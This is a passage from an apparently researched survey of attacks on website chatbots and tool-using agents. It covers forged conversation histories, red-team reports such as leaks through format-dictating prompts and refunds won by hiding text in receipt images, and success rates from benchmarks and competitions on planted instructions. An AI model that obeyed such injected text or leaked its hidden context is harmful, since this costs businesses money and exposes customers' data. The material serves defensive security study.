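The researchers told the eight developers about the flaw in October 2024, and four replied within three days. By December, the most popular plugin had moved message handling to its server. The second most popular now logs a warning about forged messages but still accepts them, because some of its features rely on editing the conversation. The other six had not fixed the flaw when the paper appeared.

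The single fix covered about half of the affected sites. The number of sites using the seven other plugins kept growing, from roughly 3,800 in August 2024 to 5,700 in April 2025. Nobody seems to have counted since. *Detectable Epistemic Attack Layers* (Giovanny, Bayuningtyas and Mukharom, 2026) repeats the survey's figures as background to its experiments.

Other recent work on website chatbots looks at different threats, in which the user is the victim and no outsider needs to attack the chatbot. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026) cites the plugin survey but studies site owners who use a chatbot to manipulate customers. *Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) examined 42 AI chat platforms and found that 21 leaked conversation titles to third-party trackers and nine leaked users' exact prompts.

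### Keeping the conversation on the server

The general remedy is for the server to keep the conversation and accept only the new message from the browser. If the browser has to send the history, the server can sign each genuine message with a secret key and reject any without a valid signature. The signature should also cover which conversation the message belongs to and its position there, since a visitor could otherwise rearrange genuine messages into a misleading history.

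Giovanny and colleagues tested this kind of check on stored conversations that they had altered. The check detected all 126 alterations for each model and raised no false alarms. A check that compares exact data should do this, so the result mainly confirms that the software worked. The comparison with filters that looked for suspicious wording is more informative, because those filters flagged 35–50% of harmless sessions.

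The server must also check who is making a request. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-15106* (2026), an entry in the vulnerability database of Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes a flaw in WPBot, a WordPress chatbot plugin that stored conversations in the site's database. The plugin didn't check whether visitors were authorised to delete conversations, so anyone could delete them by supplying a crafted user identifier. According to Rapid7's *CVE-2026-16773* (2026), outsiders could also have full transcripts emailed to themselves, along with customers' names and phone numbers.

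INCIBE's *CVE-2026-16774* (2026) describes a third flaw in the same plugin. Anyone could bypass the model and call an email function directly to send messages from the site's domain, with no login and no rate limit. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-15241* (2026) records a missing check in another plugin, made for online shops. It let strangers run requests at the owner's expense and, if an optional feature was on, read the chatbot's stored documents. A tester who used only the chat window would have missed all four flaws.

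If a site authenticates the conversation history, an attacker can still type messages. In the laboratory tests, typed messages led to misuse of the notification tool in more than a third of attempts.

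## Reports from red-team engagements

Companies hire red teams, or run their own, to attack complete applications. The testers can spend days on one target, and they can try to misuse its tools. The survey of chatbot plugins avoided doing this on live websites.

### A support assistant that kept its system prompt

*I'll Have a Raw JSON, Please* (El Yadini, 2026) describes how the security firm Quarkslab tested a client's support assistant in pre-production, an environment separate from the live service. The assistant was more elaborate than the shop's, with a router, several tool-using agents, a store of internal documents and a safety classifier. A guardrail in its system prompt made it refuse questions about itself.

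The testers did not know which model they were attacking, but they learned from an identifier in the replies that the developers had used LangChain, an open-source framework for connecting models to tools and documents.

The testers made more than 200 attempts, and the first 129 failed. Those 129 took many forms, but each asked the assistant to say something about itself. The testers then tried requests that dictated the format of the reply. The first of these also failed, but attempt 131 produced the first leak. A tester who gave up after 129 failures could have used the 3/*n* rule to put the success rate below about 2.3%, but that bound would have applied only to the kinds of attack already tried.

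The testers replayed promising inputs by hand in fresh sessions until they could reproduce the results reliably. Fresh sessions matter because a leak that depends on an hour of earlier conversation is hard for others to repeat.

The testers obtained the agents' configuration, the tool calls with their arguments, the classifier's output, and internal procedures written for support staff, but not the system prompt.

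El Yadini doesn't blame LangChain. The guardrail checked only the question, and the backend returned the model's output unfiltered. The guardrail therefore classified requests that never mentioned the assistant's workings as harmless, even when the replies exposed them.

El Yadini calls output filtering the only fix that works. With a filter, the shop's code could return only the text meant for the customer, whatever the customer had asked for. The claim seems right for tool calls and classifier results, which have a recognisable structure. It is less convincing for the staff procedures, because the model could repeat their content in ordinary prose. If customers should never see a document, the code can refuse to retrieve it for them.

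### The rest of the hidden context

A defender whose asset list contained only the system prompt would have counted Quarkslab's test as a success. From an equivalent leak at the shop, a fraudster might learn when staff approve refunds without seeing the returned goods. The classifier's output would show which messages get flagged, feedback that an outsider normally lacks. A system prompt that mostly sets the tone could be the least valuable part of the hidden context, though the shop's also contains the refund threshold.

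Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026), which draws on a year of tests on deployed agents, supports this ranking. It describes prompt leakage in single-turn chat as "mostly reputational". But in agents, many of the most damaging attacks depended on first learning details such as tool names and schemas, which testers could often get just by asking. Like OWASP's entry on hidden context, the taxonomy treats these details as one category, which also includes the structure of the system prompt.

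The extraction experiments did not measure whether a leak helps an attacker later. Microsoft's account gives some evidence that it does, but it describes frequencies only with words such as "many" and does not compare the results with attacks made without the leaked details.

### Microsoft's tests of more than 100 products

*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) summarises more than 80 operations that Microsoft's red team ran between 2021 and October 2024. According to SC Media's *Microsoft shares insights from red teaming 100 GenAI products*, 45% of the products were apps and features, 24% models, 16% plugins and 15% copilots, Microsoft's term for AI assistants. About three-quarters were therefore more than a bare model.

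The team starts from the harm an attack could do and works backwards to the ways of causing it. At the shop, it would start with an unauthorised refund and look for every way to get one, including ways that don't involve the chat.

Bullwinkel and colleagues found that simple techniques often work as well as gradient-based ones, and sometimes better. Gradient-based attacks use a model's internal calculations to optimise an input and typically require full access to the model, which most commercial systems don't give. Their paper partly relies on the phishing study by Apruzzese and colleagues that NIST also cites, so the paper and NIST aren't fully independent sources on this point.

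In one of Microsoft's own operations, testers used handwritten injections to discover internal functions, then planted instructions that led the system to run those functions and send out private user data. But the paper gives no success rates for simple and gradient-based attacks on the same targets.

Four of the paper's five case studies concern a model's behaviour, such as gender bias in generated images. The fifth concerns an ordinary software flaw. A video-processing application used an outdated component that let a malicious file make the server send requests to internal systems. The owners updated the component and cut it off from the network.

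Bullwinkel and colleagues also explain why one harmful reply is weak evidence of risk. The testers may not know how likely the same prompt is to work again, and they have little insight into why it worked. For the study of gender bias, the team sent each prompt 50 times and labelled the images by hand. Quarkslab's replays partly meet this objection by showing that the leaks were not flukes, but Quarkslab writes "reliably" rather than giving a rate.

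### What the testers needed to know about the model

*5 lessons from red teaming AI applications* (Daniels and Muneer, 2026) describes a banking chatbot that Mandiant, Google Cloud's security business, tested in pre-production. The testers found an exposed endpoint with a SQL injection flaw and took control of the database server without involving the model.

The browser also sent the conversation history back to the server, as it did with eight of the plugins in the website survey. The testers forged system messages in that history and got the chatbot to make unauthorised changes to customers' accounts.

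*From the AI Red Teaming Diary* (Nastaj, 2025) recounts five findings from the security firm SecuRing. At a logistics company, Nastaj used traditional fuzzing on the chat and made the software fail. The error message contained internal settings and, for another client's identifier, a secret key to a Copilot service.

In another engagement from 2026, Quarkslab started with an ordinary account on a live medical assistant and ended with control of an administrator's account. The web page displayed the model's output without sanitizing it, and the server did not check who owned a conversation. The attack also required an administrator to open a link.

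Kroll's *Uncovering LLM Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes a case similar to the shop's. A retailer's application read pictures of receipts and paid refunds automatically unless something looked wrong. The testers added text to a receipt image and got a refund approved that should have gone to manual review.

| Finding | Reported by | Knowledge of language models needed | Main fault |
|---|---|---|---|
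| Tool calls and staff procedures disclosed | El Yadini | How they respond to instructions about format | Unfiltered output |
| Control of a bank's database server | Daniels and Muneer | None | SQL injection |
| Unauthorised account changes | Daniels and Muneer | That they act on system messages | Unverified history |
| Service key disclosed | Nastaj | None | Secret in an error message |
| Possible access to internal systems | Bullwinkel and colleagues | None | Outdated component |
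| Administrator's account taken over | Quarkslab | That they will repeat supplied text | Unsafe display of output, no ownership check |
| Refund approved without review | Kroll | That they may obey text in an image | Approval left to the model |

None of these findings required the model's weights or even its name. Three required no knowledge of language models, and the other four required only the general knowledge an experienced tester brings to any target. The shop would therefore gain little by hiding which model it rents. Knowing the model can still save a tester time. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that a small model may not understand encoded instructions, which would make testing it with them a waste of effort.

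Access to the surrounding code would probably have saved Quarkslab more time. Its testers would have seen that the backend returned the model's output unfiltered, without having to collect 129 refusals first. For this reason, the security firm SRLabs tests first as an ordinary user, then with knowledge of the prompt structure and tool connections, and finally with access to the code.

SRLabs' *AI Security*, a page advertising the firm's red-team engagements, describes a company assistant with its debugging mode left on. The debugging mode exposed administrative credentials and, through them, the assistant's identity tokens, so no attack on the model was needed. SRLabs reports that ordinary flaws like this one have been the easiest way into the AI systems it has tested. But the firm tests configuration first and the model last, so a case that ended at an early stage can't show whether the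 model would have been harder to attack.

In October 2025, NVIDIA's internal red team, which had tested dozens of applications, listed its three most significant findings: applications that run code written by the model, poor access permissions on retrieved documents, and pages that leak data by displaying links or images from the model's output. An attacker may use prompt injection to exploit any of these, but developers can fix much of this in the software around the model.

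### The argument over Eurostar's chatbot

Testers don't always agree on what counts as a vulnerability. In December 2025 the security firm Pen Test Partners reported four flaws in train operator Eurostar's public chatbot. According to CX Today's *Eurostar’s Chatbot Goes Off the Rails, Security Firm Finds*, a visitor could bypass the guardrail, extract information through prompt injection and run a script in their own chat window, and the server did not properly verify conversation and message identifiers.

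mldangelo, who works on the red-teaming tool Promptfoo, replied that most of this was not a vulnerability. Pen Test Partners had not shown access to anyone else's data or any unauthorised action. A visitor who gets past the guardrail of a chatbot with no tools only gets different text, and a script that runs in the attacker's own browser harms nobody else. Pen Test Partners had itself conceded that the problems were not desperately serious.

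mldangelo's standard is sensible for rating harm that someone has demonstrated. However, it favours commissioned tests, because Pen Test Partners worked under Eurostar's vulnerability disclosure programme, where trying to reach other people's conversations would have been out of scope. The missing evidence of harm partly reflects that restriction.

Commissioned tests on other systems show that similar flaws can be serious. Quarkslab combined unsafe output with a missing ownership check to reach an administrator, and Mandiant's testers used a forged history to change bank accounts. Neither result shows that Eurostar's customers were at risk, because the damage depended on features of those two applications.

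### Chosen cases and missing denominators

In 2025, Kroll completed more than 100 assessments of systems with generative AI, but its article describes only five clients, one of which was still building its chatbot. The examples come from the whole period since Kroll launched the service, not just 2025, so dividing them by the number of assessments that year wouldn't give a valid rate. Kroll says its assessments "frequently" found prompt injection but gives no number.

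A firm that sells red-team tests has little reason to publish one that found no failures, and its clients may refuse to let it describe the most embarrassing results. Published cases may therefore make failures seem more common than they are and leave out some of the worst ones.

Confidentiality also limits what readers can check. El Yadini demonstrates the attack on a laboratory copy, an assistant for an invented health insurer with five agents, four tools and four fictional procedures. It runs on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini because the customer's model was unknown. El Yadini warns that this simpler system shows how the attack works, not its success rates in the engagement. The copy shows that an application designed this way can leak, but it isn't independent evidence of why the customer's assistant leaked, because Quarkslab built it to return unfiltered output.

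Quarkslab tested a support assistant and Mandiant tested a banking chatbot, both in pre-production, so the owners had a chance to fix the flaws before customers used the systems. Pre-production tests don't show whether staff watching a live service would have noticed 129 refused questions and blocked the account.

Cyentia Institute's *State of Pentesting Report 2026* (2026) draws on a much larger base of more than 16,500 tests that the security firm Cobalt carried out at nearly 3,000 organisations. Testers rated 32% of the findings from AI and LLM tests as high risk, compared with 12% of findings from all tests. The 32% is a share of findings, so it doesn't measure how many AI applications had a serious flaw. It would rise if testers stopped reporting minor problems, even if no application became less secure.

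Cyentia Institute also reports that organisations had resolved only 38% of the high-risk findings from AI and LLM tests. This was the lowest share for any type of test, though up from 21% a year earlier. A flaw that testers find before launch may therefore remain in the live application.

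## Benchmarks and competitions that attack the tools

The shop's assistant can expose a secret by revealing its system prompt, but it can also lose the shop money by wrongly calling the refund tool. The payment system receives that call as a valid request from the shop's own software. Researchers have built benchmarks and run public competitions to measure how often attackers can cause wrongful tool calls.

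### The assistant as a confused deputy

Norm Hardy described the confused deputy problem in 1988, using the example of a compiler on a shared computer. The compiler had permission to write to a directory that also contained the billing records. A user without that permission told the compiler to save output under the billing file's name, and the compiler overwrote the records. The operating system had checked the compiler's permission but not the user's.

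The shop has the same problem if its tools run under one account with access to every order. Per-user permissions, such as the order-number check described earlier, remove most of the danger.

| What a customer tries to get | If only the system prompt forbids it | If code checks the customer's permissions |
|---|---|---|
| A stranger's address | Possible | Blocked |
| A refund on a stranger's order | Possible | Blocked |
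| A refund on their own order above the staff limit | Possible | Blocked, if the code also enforces the limit |
| A refund for their own parcel, which they falsely say never arrived | Possible | Still possible |

In the last case, the customer is entitled to request a refund on the order, and a permission check can't verify their story. The shop would need another check, such as comparing the claim with the courier's delivery record.

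### A hostile customer and a hostile reviewer

The black-box endpoint model fully describes the customer in the table, an attacker who sends messages to the endpoint, misuses the tools within their own session, and sees every reply.

A hostile reviewer uses indirect injection instead. If the shop adds product reviews to its document store, the reviewer can plant an instruction in a review and wait for someone else to ask about the product. They can't send messages to the victim's session and may never learn what happened there.

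Per-user permissions give less protection here, because the victim is allowed to look up their own address. The reviewer still needs a way to benefit, such as a tool that can email anyone. A refund tool that pays only the card used for the order would not help them. The danger is greater if staff use the same assistant, because the planted instruction could then trigger actions that only staff may take.

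The reviewer can practice the attack by opening an account, asking about the product, and rewriting the review until the attack works. The black-box endpoint model covers this practice but not the ability to post the review, which NIST calls resource control. It also leaves out the attack on the victim, whose question and earlier conversation the reviewer doesn't know. A tester can cover both by posting the review from one account and asking about the product from another, but only if the threat model allows the attacker to write reviews.

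### Benchmarks of planted instructions

Gray Swan's newest competition, Indirect Prompt Injection Black, offered $300,000 in prizes and released new scenarios each week until 2 November 2026. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI sponsored it. The article appeared during the contest and gives no success rates.

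*Beyond Instruction Override* (2026), a benchmark from November, reports that without any defence, planted attacks succeeded 23.2% of the time against DeepSeek V3.1, 20.6% against Claude Sonnet 4, 17.4% against Kimi K2.5, 12.9% against GLM-5 and 11.1% against Claude Sonnet 4.5. Spotlighting, a defence that marks untrusted text for the model, reduced the rate for Sonnet 4.5 to 8.1% but for DeepSeek only to 22.1%.

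*INFUSE* (October 2026) shows that the measured success rate of attacks depends on the judge. On average, a language model judged 19.6% of attack runs successful, while a rule-based check counted 15.4%. The tested models explicitly refused in at most 1% of runs, so a shop that searched its logs for refusals would miss nearly all attacks, whether they failed or succeeded.

These rates probably overstate the risk for a shop that uses one of the newest models. In July, OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reported that the company's latest models had saturated commonly used robustness tests. The system cards discussed earlier give rates below 1% for newer Claude models on a fixed list of attacks.

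*AgentSecBench*, from May 2026, compares defences rather than models. It ran eight attacks and eight harmless controls in each of three tests, with each of six defences on two models, for 576 runs. In the tool test, a tool's output contains an instruction to choose a forbidden action. In the retrieval test, the model's input contains a secret that belongs to another customer of the same system. The table gives the number of successful attacks out of 16 for each defence.

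| Defence | Forbidden action chosen | Secret leaked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 3 |
| Markers around untrusted text | 11 | 9 |
| Filter for suspicious wording | 0 | 2 |
| List of permitted tools | 0 | 3 |
| Removal of other customers' data | 16 | 0 |
| All of these combined | 0 | 0 |

The list of permitted tools prevented every forbidden action because the defence deleted the forbidden tool's name before the model read the text. Removing other customers' data before the model could read it also prevented every leak. The markers removed nothing from the text, and more secrets leaked with them than without them.

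The success rates themselves say little about the shop. The two models have only 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, the attacks did not adapt, and no tool actually ran. The more useful result is a bound on the probability that a forbidden action takes place:

*P* ≤ *r* [*qp* + (1 − *q*)*δ*].

Here *q* is the probability that the forbidden instruction reaches the model, *p* is the probability that the model then follows it, *δ* is the probability that the model proposes the forbidden action without having read the instruction, and *r* is the probability that a later check lets the action through. If the instruction always reaches the model and the model obeys 94% of the time, as in the undefended tool test, a check that misses 1% of forbidden actions would keep the overall probability below 1%.

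*r* must be the worst-case value, because an attacker will look for the actions that the check misses. At the shop, a correct ownership check makes *r* zero for strangers' orders, but it doesn't prevent false claims about the customer's own parcels.

### Two public competitions

Gray Swan ran two earlier competitions with support from several AI companies and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) and *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) report the results.

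| | Dziemian and colleagues | Zou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Published | March 2026 | July 2025 |
| Attack route | Planted content only | Chat and planted content |
| Participants | 464 | Almost 2,000 |
| Attempts | 271,588 | About 1.8 million |
| Successes | 8,648 | Over 62,000 |
| Models | 13 | 22 |
| Scenarios | 41 | 44 |
| Prize money | $40,000 | $171,800 |

In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe, the success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 17-fold difference. The difference is smaller when counted by scenario. At least one attack worked against Gemini in all 37 scenarios of the main rounds, and against Opus in 13.

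In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent carried out the harmful action and hid it from the user. Gemini carried out the action in about 16% of attempts, roughly twice the official success rate for attacks against it. The shop would lose the same money on an unauthorised refund whether or not the assistant mentioned it, so the official rates understate this kind of risk.

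Attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded 1.0% of the time in this competition and 11.1% in *Beyond Instruction Override*. The two rates measure different things, and neither is the model's overall attack success rate. The competition required concealment and counted all attempts, including participants' early drafts.

Dziemian and colleagues also reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on all the models. The attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on the others, but none of those that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus 4.5. Many attacks failed when rerun on the same model they had originally beaten. Each attempt in the competition had run only once, so some of the successes were partly luck.

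The competition from 2025 is more useful for comparing the hostile customer with the hostile reviewer because it included both routes.

| Kind of violation | Through the chat | Through planted content |
|---|---|---|
| Leak of confidential information | 7.8% | 29.8% |
| Prohibited content | 4.8% | 15.9% |
| Prohibited action | 4.2% | 36.8% |
| All violations | 5.7% | 27.1% |

Planted content had almost nine times the success rate of chat in causing prohibited actions. The gap may be smaller for a live shop, because participants who planted content could watch the agent's response and try again, while the reviewer can do so only in rehearsal. These rates are shares of sessions. Overall, 12.7% of sessions succeeded, but only about 3.4% of attempts did (62,000 of 1.8 million).

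Zou and colleagues illustrate the chat route with a user who gets a medical assistant to open another patient's records. A permission check in the records tool would have stopped this, whatever the model did. The competition measured how well models follow rules written for them, so its results apply best to applications that rely on the model to enforce their rules.

The researchers later selected 4,700 of the best attacks and tested them on 19 models, all of which are now old. One attempt was enough to cause a violation in 20% to 60% of scenarios, depending on the model, and ten attempts were enough in nearly all scenarios for most models.

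### The US government's hijacking tests

In January 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a part of NIST, described its own tests in *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*. CAISI staff used AgentDojo, a public benchmark with simulated office, travel, messaging and banking tools. The tests targeted an agent running on Anthropic's October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

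The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK institute then developed new attacks using some of the office tasks and tested them on the rest, where the best one succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the other three environments.

This is closer to the reviewer's situation than the competitions are, because the testers wrote the attacks without seeing the tasks during which the agent would encounter them. It suggests that rehearsal can prepare an attacker for a session they never see. The 81% figure is out of date, but the rise from 11% supports Anthropic's warning about fixed lists of attacks.

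CAISI also repeated attacks on five harmful tasks 25 times each. The average success rate rose from 57% for one attempt to 80% for 25, well short of the almost 100% that the repeated-attempts formula predicts. The average also combined tasks of very different severity, from sending an innocuous email to stealing and deleting a user's files and then demanding a ransom. At the shop, an average over harmless tool calls and refunds would hide the success rate for refunds, which the owner most needs to know.

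In 2026 CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reported that a separate evaluation had found DeepSeek's models easier to hijack than leading American ones.

### When thousands of successes are the same attack

*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, November 2026) tested whether a larger collection of successful injections, for example 7,000 rather than 4,000, is more useful for defence.

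They ran two automated attack programs, RL-Hammer and PISmith, against two small open models on 560 practice tasks. They then trained copies of each model to resist the attacks that one program or the other had found. Finally, they tried three unfamiliar kinds of attack on 40 new tasks. The last two columns show how many of these tasks the most successful kind hijacked.

| Model and training method | RL-Hammer's successes | PISmith's successes | Hijacked after RL-Hammer training | Hijacked after PISmith training |
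|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 4,282 | 7,132 | 11 of 40 | 19 of 40 |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised training | 4,282 | 7,132 | 6 of 40 | 5 of 40 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 1,671 | 1,783 | 10 of 40 | 11 of 40 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, supervised training | 1,671 | 1,783 | 6 of 40 | 8 of 40 |

The larger collection produced the weaker defence in three of the four comparisons, but only the first difference is large; the others amount to one or two tasks. Zorz (2026) notes in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that the 40 tasks were also known weak spots, because simple attacks had already succeeded on them against the unprotected Qwen model.

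He and colleagues think the programs found a few techniques that worked and kept reusing them. Both programs encourage variety but measure it by differences in wording. RL-Hammer's developers had reported that their program could satisfy such a measure by changing capitalization or adding irrelevant text.

To test this explanation, He and colleagues had a language model describe how each successful attack redirected the agent. They measured how well the techniques in each collection explained an unfamiliar family of attacks, on a scale from 0 to 1. On the Qwen model, the score for RL-Hammer's collection levelled off at about 0.20, and the score for PISmith's stopped improving early in the run, so thousands of later successes seem to have added little.

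This evidence is indirect. It doesn't show how many of the 7,132 attacks shared a technique, and it uses only one unfamiliar family and an automated grader. He and colleagues also built a program that is rewarded for finding new techniques, and its collection reached about 0.60. Attackers who kept adapting beat the agents they trained with the full PIPETTE system on at most 10% of the 40 tasks. The system also changed how the agents learned, so this result can't be attributed entirely to the greater variety of attacks.

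Human competitors also reuse attacks. Dziemian and colleagues removed only exact duplicates for the same model and scenario, so an attack that differed by a single character counted as new. They found one group of 63 nearly identical attacks, all written by one participant, that worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. The 2025 contest gave participants a reason to reuse a working attack, because some of its prizes depended on the number of successes.

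A developer might need only one repair to address those 63 successes, but for someone assessing risk, the important fact is that the same idea worked in 21 scenarios. A useful report would therefore give the total number of successes, the number of distinct techniques, and the number of goals they reached. *PI-Hunter* (2026), a tool for finding instructions planted in an agent's surroundings, comes closer to this by scoring the diversity of what it finds.

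People who fuzz ordinary programs can remove duplicates more easily, because they can group crashes by where in the code the program failed. A successful prompt injection leaves no such location, so someone has to decide whether two attacks use the same technique.

Repetition also affects success rates. An attacker who sends one ineffective attack 500 times adds 500 failures to the denominator and makes the model look more secure, while an attacker who reuses an effective one makes the same model look weaker. Repetition has less effect on the number of scenarios broken.

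### Competition conditions and a live shop

Participants in the competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe could see the whole conversation before writing an attack, knew the exact tool call they had to cause, and could test an attack repeatedly before submitting it. The organisers had asked companies to switch off any extra filters around their models. A hostile reviewer at the shop would know less, face whatever filters the shop had installed, and risk losing their account after repeated failures.

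Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to single-turn attacks. A skilled attacker could succeed more often, because the rates average over participants of very different ability, and a few people contributed a large share of the successes. The contest also excluded multi-turn attacks, which a hostile customer at the shop could use.

Simulated tools make it safe to test harmful actions, but they may also change the result. In some scenarios, a language model invented the tool's output. The coding scenarios, which used real software projects and material from real sessions, had the lowest attack success rate, at 2.5%, compared with 4.8% for the tool scenarios. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that realism may explain the difference, perhaps because the coding sessions resembled the models' safety training. But coding tasks also differ from shopping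 or banking in other ways, so the comparison doesn't establish that realism is the cause.

The newest contest removes one of these differences. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that every model on the public platform has its guardrails on. The best performer on the original platform was a lawyer from Melbourne, but Fredrikson said that attacking agents takes more technical skill than attacking chatbots did, and that fewer people can now do it.

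Prizes attract people who would never commit fraud, but they are a weaker incentive than a criminal has. Dziemian and colleagues' $40,000 in prizes comes to less than $5 per successful attack, while a false refund on a pair of shoes would pay more each time it worked.

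## What honeypots and incident counts show attackers doing

Benchmarks, contests and commissioned tests show what attackers can achieve when asked to try. Evidence about uninvited attackers comes from the traffic that security firms record on decoy servers and from OWASP's count of failures listed in public databases.

A honeypot is a decoy computer that looks worth attacking. Its operator connects it to the internet and logs everything that arrives. Because it serves no real users, almost all the traffic comes from people or programs looking for targets, including some researchers.

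### Two sets of honeypot logs

The threat intelligence firm GreyNoise ran decoys that imitated Ollama, a program for running open models on a user's own server. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the decoys logged 91,403 attack sessions, including two campaigns.

The first campaign tried to make the decoys open connections to outside servers, which is an ordinary web attack. It came from 62 addresses in 27 countries, but 99% of the attacks had the same network fingerprint, so the senders probably shared a tool. GreyNoise thinks the senders were probably security researchers or bug bounty hunters. However, a burst of 1,688 sessions in 48 hours over Christmas made it suspect that some were doing more than the rules clearly allowed.

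The second campaign accounted for 80,469 sessions, or 88% of the total. Two IP addresses sent all of them in the eleven days after 28 December. They tried more than 70 model endpoints, covering every major model family, with deliberately harmless messages. Most were greetings or easy general-knowledge questions, and some were empty. GreyNoise thinks the sender wanted to learn, without setting off an alarm, which models would answer.

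According to GreyNoise, the sender was looking for misconfigured proxies. A company may run a proxy that holds its API key and forwards requests from its own programs to a model provider. If the proxy doesn't check who is calling, a stranger can use the model at the company's expense.

GreyNoise attributes this campaign to a professional attacker building a list of targets. Its best evidence is that both addresses had a history of attempts to exploit other software, involving more than 200 vulnerabilities. Its argument that 80,000 requests represent an investment is less convincing, because the campaign averaged about five sessions a minute, which a simple script can manage. News reports such as Arghire's *LLMs in Attacker Crosshairs, Warns Threat Intel Firm* repeat GreyNoise's assessment without adding evidence.

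Zenity Labs, the research arm of a firm that sells security for AI agents, ran a wider range of decoys from 22 February to 3 June 2026. The decoys imitated Ollama, LiteLLM (a proxy for many models), LangServe (which puts LangChain applications online) and the agent software OpenClaw.

| What the sender did | Requests | Addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Checked that the server was running, or read its version | About 60,000 | 235 |
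| Read the list of available models | About 31,000 | About 1,000 |
| Asked the model to identify itself | 446 | 57 |

Checks that the server was running produced the most requests, but about four times as many addresses read the model list as made those checks. The list gives the same information as identity questions without a conversation, so the low count of those questions (446) doesn't show a lack of interest in which model was running.

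A few machines can account for most of such totals. One address sent the same greeting 2,619 times to each of eight models. Another sent about 23,000 greetings to 31 models while trying 40 different API keys. If Zenity Labs counted these roughly 44,000 requests as checks that the server was running, the two addresses produced nearly three-quarters of the total in the first row.

Some senders also tested what the model could do by trying calculations, function calls and file access, and some asked for the system prompt. These attempts are the most relevant to the shop's system prompt and tools, but Zenity Labs gives no separate count for them, so it is unclear how often uninvited outsiders try such attacks.

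Zenity Labs suspects a broad malicious campaign, but acknowledges that researchers use the same techniques. It cites the volume of requests, the lack of any verified purpose, and flags from other security services, which had marked nine of the ten busiest addresses as suspicious or malicious. The flags are only moderate evidence, because a research scanner that contacts thousands of strangers' servers may also get flagged. Researchers do look for these servers, and SentinelOne's *Silent Brothers* and Censys' *Ollama Drama* both report surveys of publicly reachable Ollama servers.

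GreyNoise and Zenity Labs also have a commercial interest in showing that attackers are active, which is a reason to trust the counts more than the descriptions of who sent the requests and why.

### What the decoys would miss

Most of these decoys imitated exposed model servers or proxies rather than finished applications. These servers answer on predictable ports, and many accept requests in a standard format. The shop's assistant has its own web address and request format and requires a login, so a program that scans the internet for Ollama would miss it.

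The decoys were also anonymous model servers with no orders behind them, so a fraudster seeking a refund for shoes they kept would have no reason to contact them. The small number of known prompt attacks in the logs is therefore not evidence that customers rarely try to trick shop assistants.

Honeypot logs probably also overrepresent crude, automated attackers, because careful ones may recognise a decoy and leave. Censys, for example, noticed that some apparent Ollama servers were running an implausible number of unrelated services, and one was already labelled a honeypot.

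A closer test would be a decoy shop with a working assistant, fake orders and a refund tool that issues no real refunds. Its operator would have to attract dishonest customers, which is harder than waiting for a scanner to find it. Companies that run real assistants have better evidence in their logs, but they rarely publish it.

### Computing power as an asset

Much of the recorded probing is best explained as a search for a model to use for free. Zenity Labs calls a large, capable or uncensored model "a prize in itself". An attacker who only wants to use such a model doesn't need to extract a system prompt or misuse a refund tool.

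Attackers can find exposed Ollama servers on many kinds of networks. In SentinelOne's survey, the largest cloud companies hosted 32% of these servers, and telecom and home networks hosted another 32%. Servers at small cloud providers tended to stay online longer and were more often running a model when SentinelOne checked.

The usual list of system prompt, tools and outputs omits this asset. Attacks on availability, discussed earlier under rate limits, cover only part of it. A saboteur wants to run up the shop's bill or stop the assistant from working, while a freeloader wants it to keep working and hopes nobody notices.

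A short exchange with Claude Fable 5.2 costs about 2.8 cents, as worked out earlier. Someone who sent the shop's assistant 7,300 such messages a day, about the rate of the campaign GreyNoise recorded, would cost the shop roughly $200 a day. The real figure would be higher because the model also processes the hidden context each time.

A freeloader could persuade the assistant to do unrelated work through the chat itself. This may not be the easiest route, because in laboratory tests by Kaya and colleagues, firm system prompts blocked almost all typed requests for code. An unprotected proxy or an endpoint that skips the login check would suit the freeloader better because neither requires tricking the model. One of the shop plugins described earlier lacked such a check.

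Limiting the number of messages isn't enough to limit the loss. Eilon Cohen of Pillar Security told the security firm ReversingLabs that one request to an agent can set off dozens or hundreds of further operations, because the agent may call the model again, query other services and retry failed steps. Cohen recommends a budget for each user and session, with limits on the number of steps and tool calls. A single spending cap for the whole shop would limit its bill, but one freeloader could use it up and leave real customers without an assistant.

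### How OWASP ranked the risks in 2026

Earlier editions of OWASP's Top 10 for LLM Applications relied on practitioners' judgement. ReversingLabs reports that for the 2026 edition, the project also collected 7,714 records from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms caused by AI. It then built text classifiers, which identified 6,639 records with enough detail to use.

The practitioner vote counted for three-quarters of the final ranking and the incident data for one-quarter. The project's leaders wanted the data to move a risk up or down where it clearly contradicted the vote, but did not want one unusual year to override hundreds of experts. Steve Wilson, who co-led the project, told ReversingLabs that this was the first time there had been enough data to affect the result. Constantin (2026) notes in *The hardest AI security problems now live in what an agent is* that Wilson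 also works for Exabeam, a security company.

Seven of the ten risks concern the assets discussed here.

| OWASP risk | Main asset at stake for the shop | Rank in 2025 | Rank in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Any of them | 1 | 1 |
| Sensitive information disclosure | Outputs | 2 | 2 |
| Excessive agency | Tools | 6 | 3 |
| Unbounded consumption | Computing power | 10 | 6 |
| Misinformation | Outputs | 9 | 7 |
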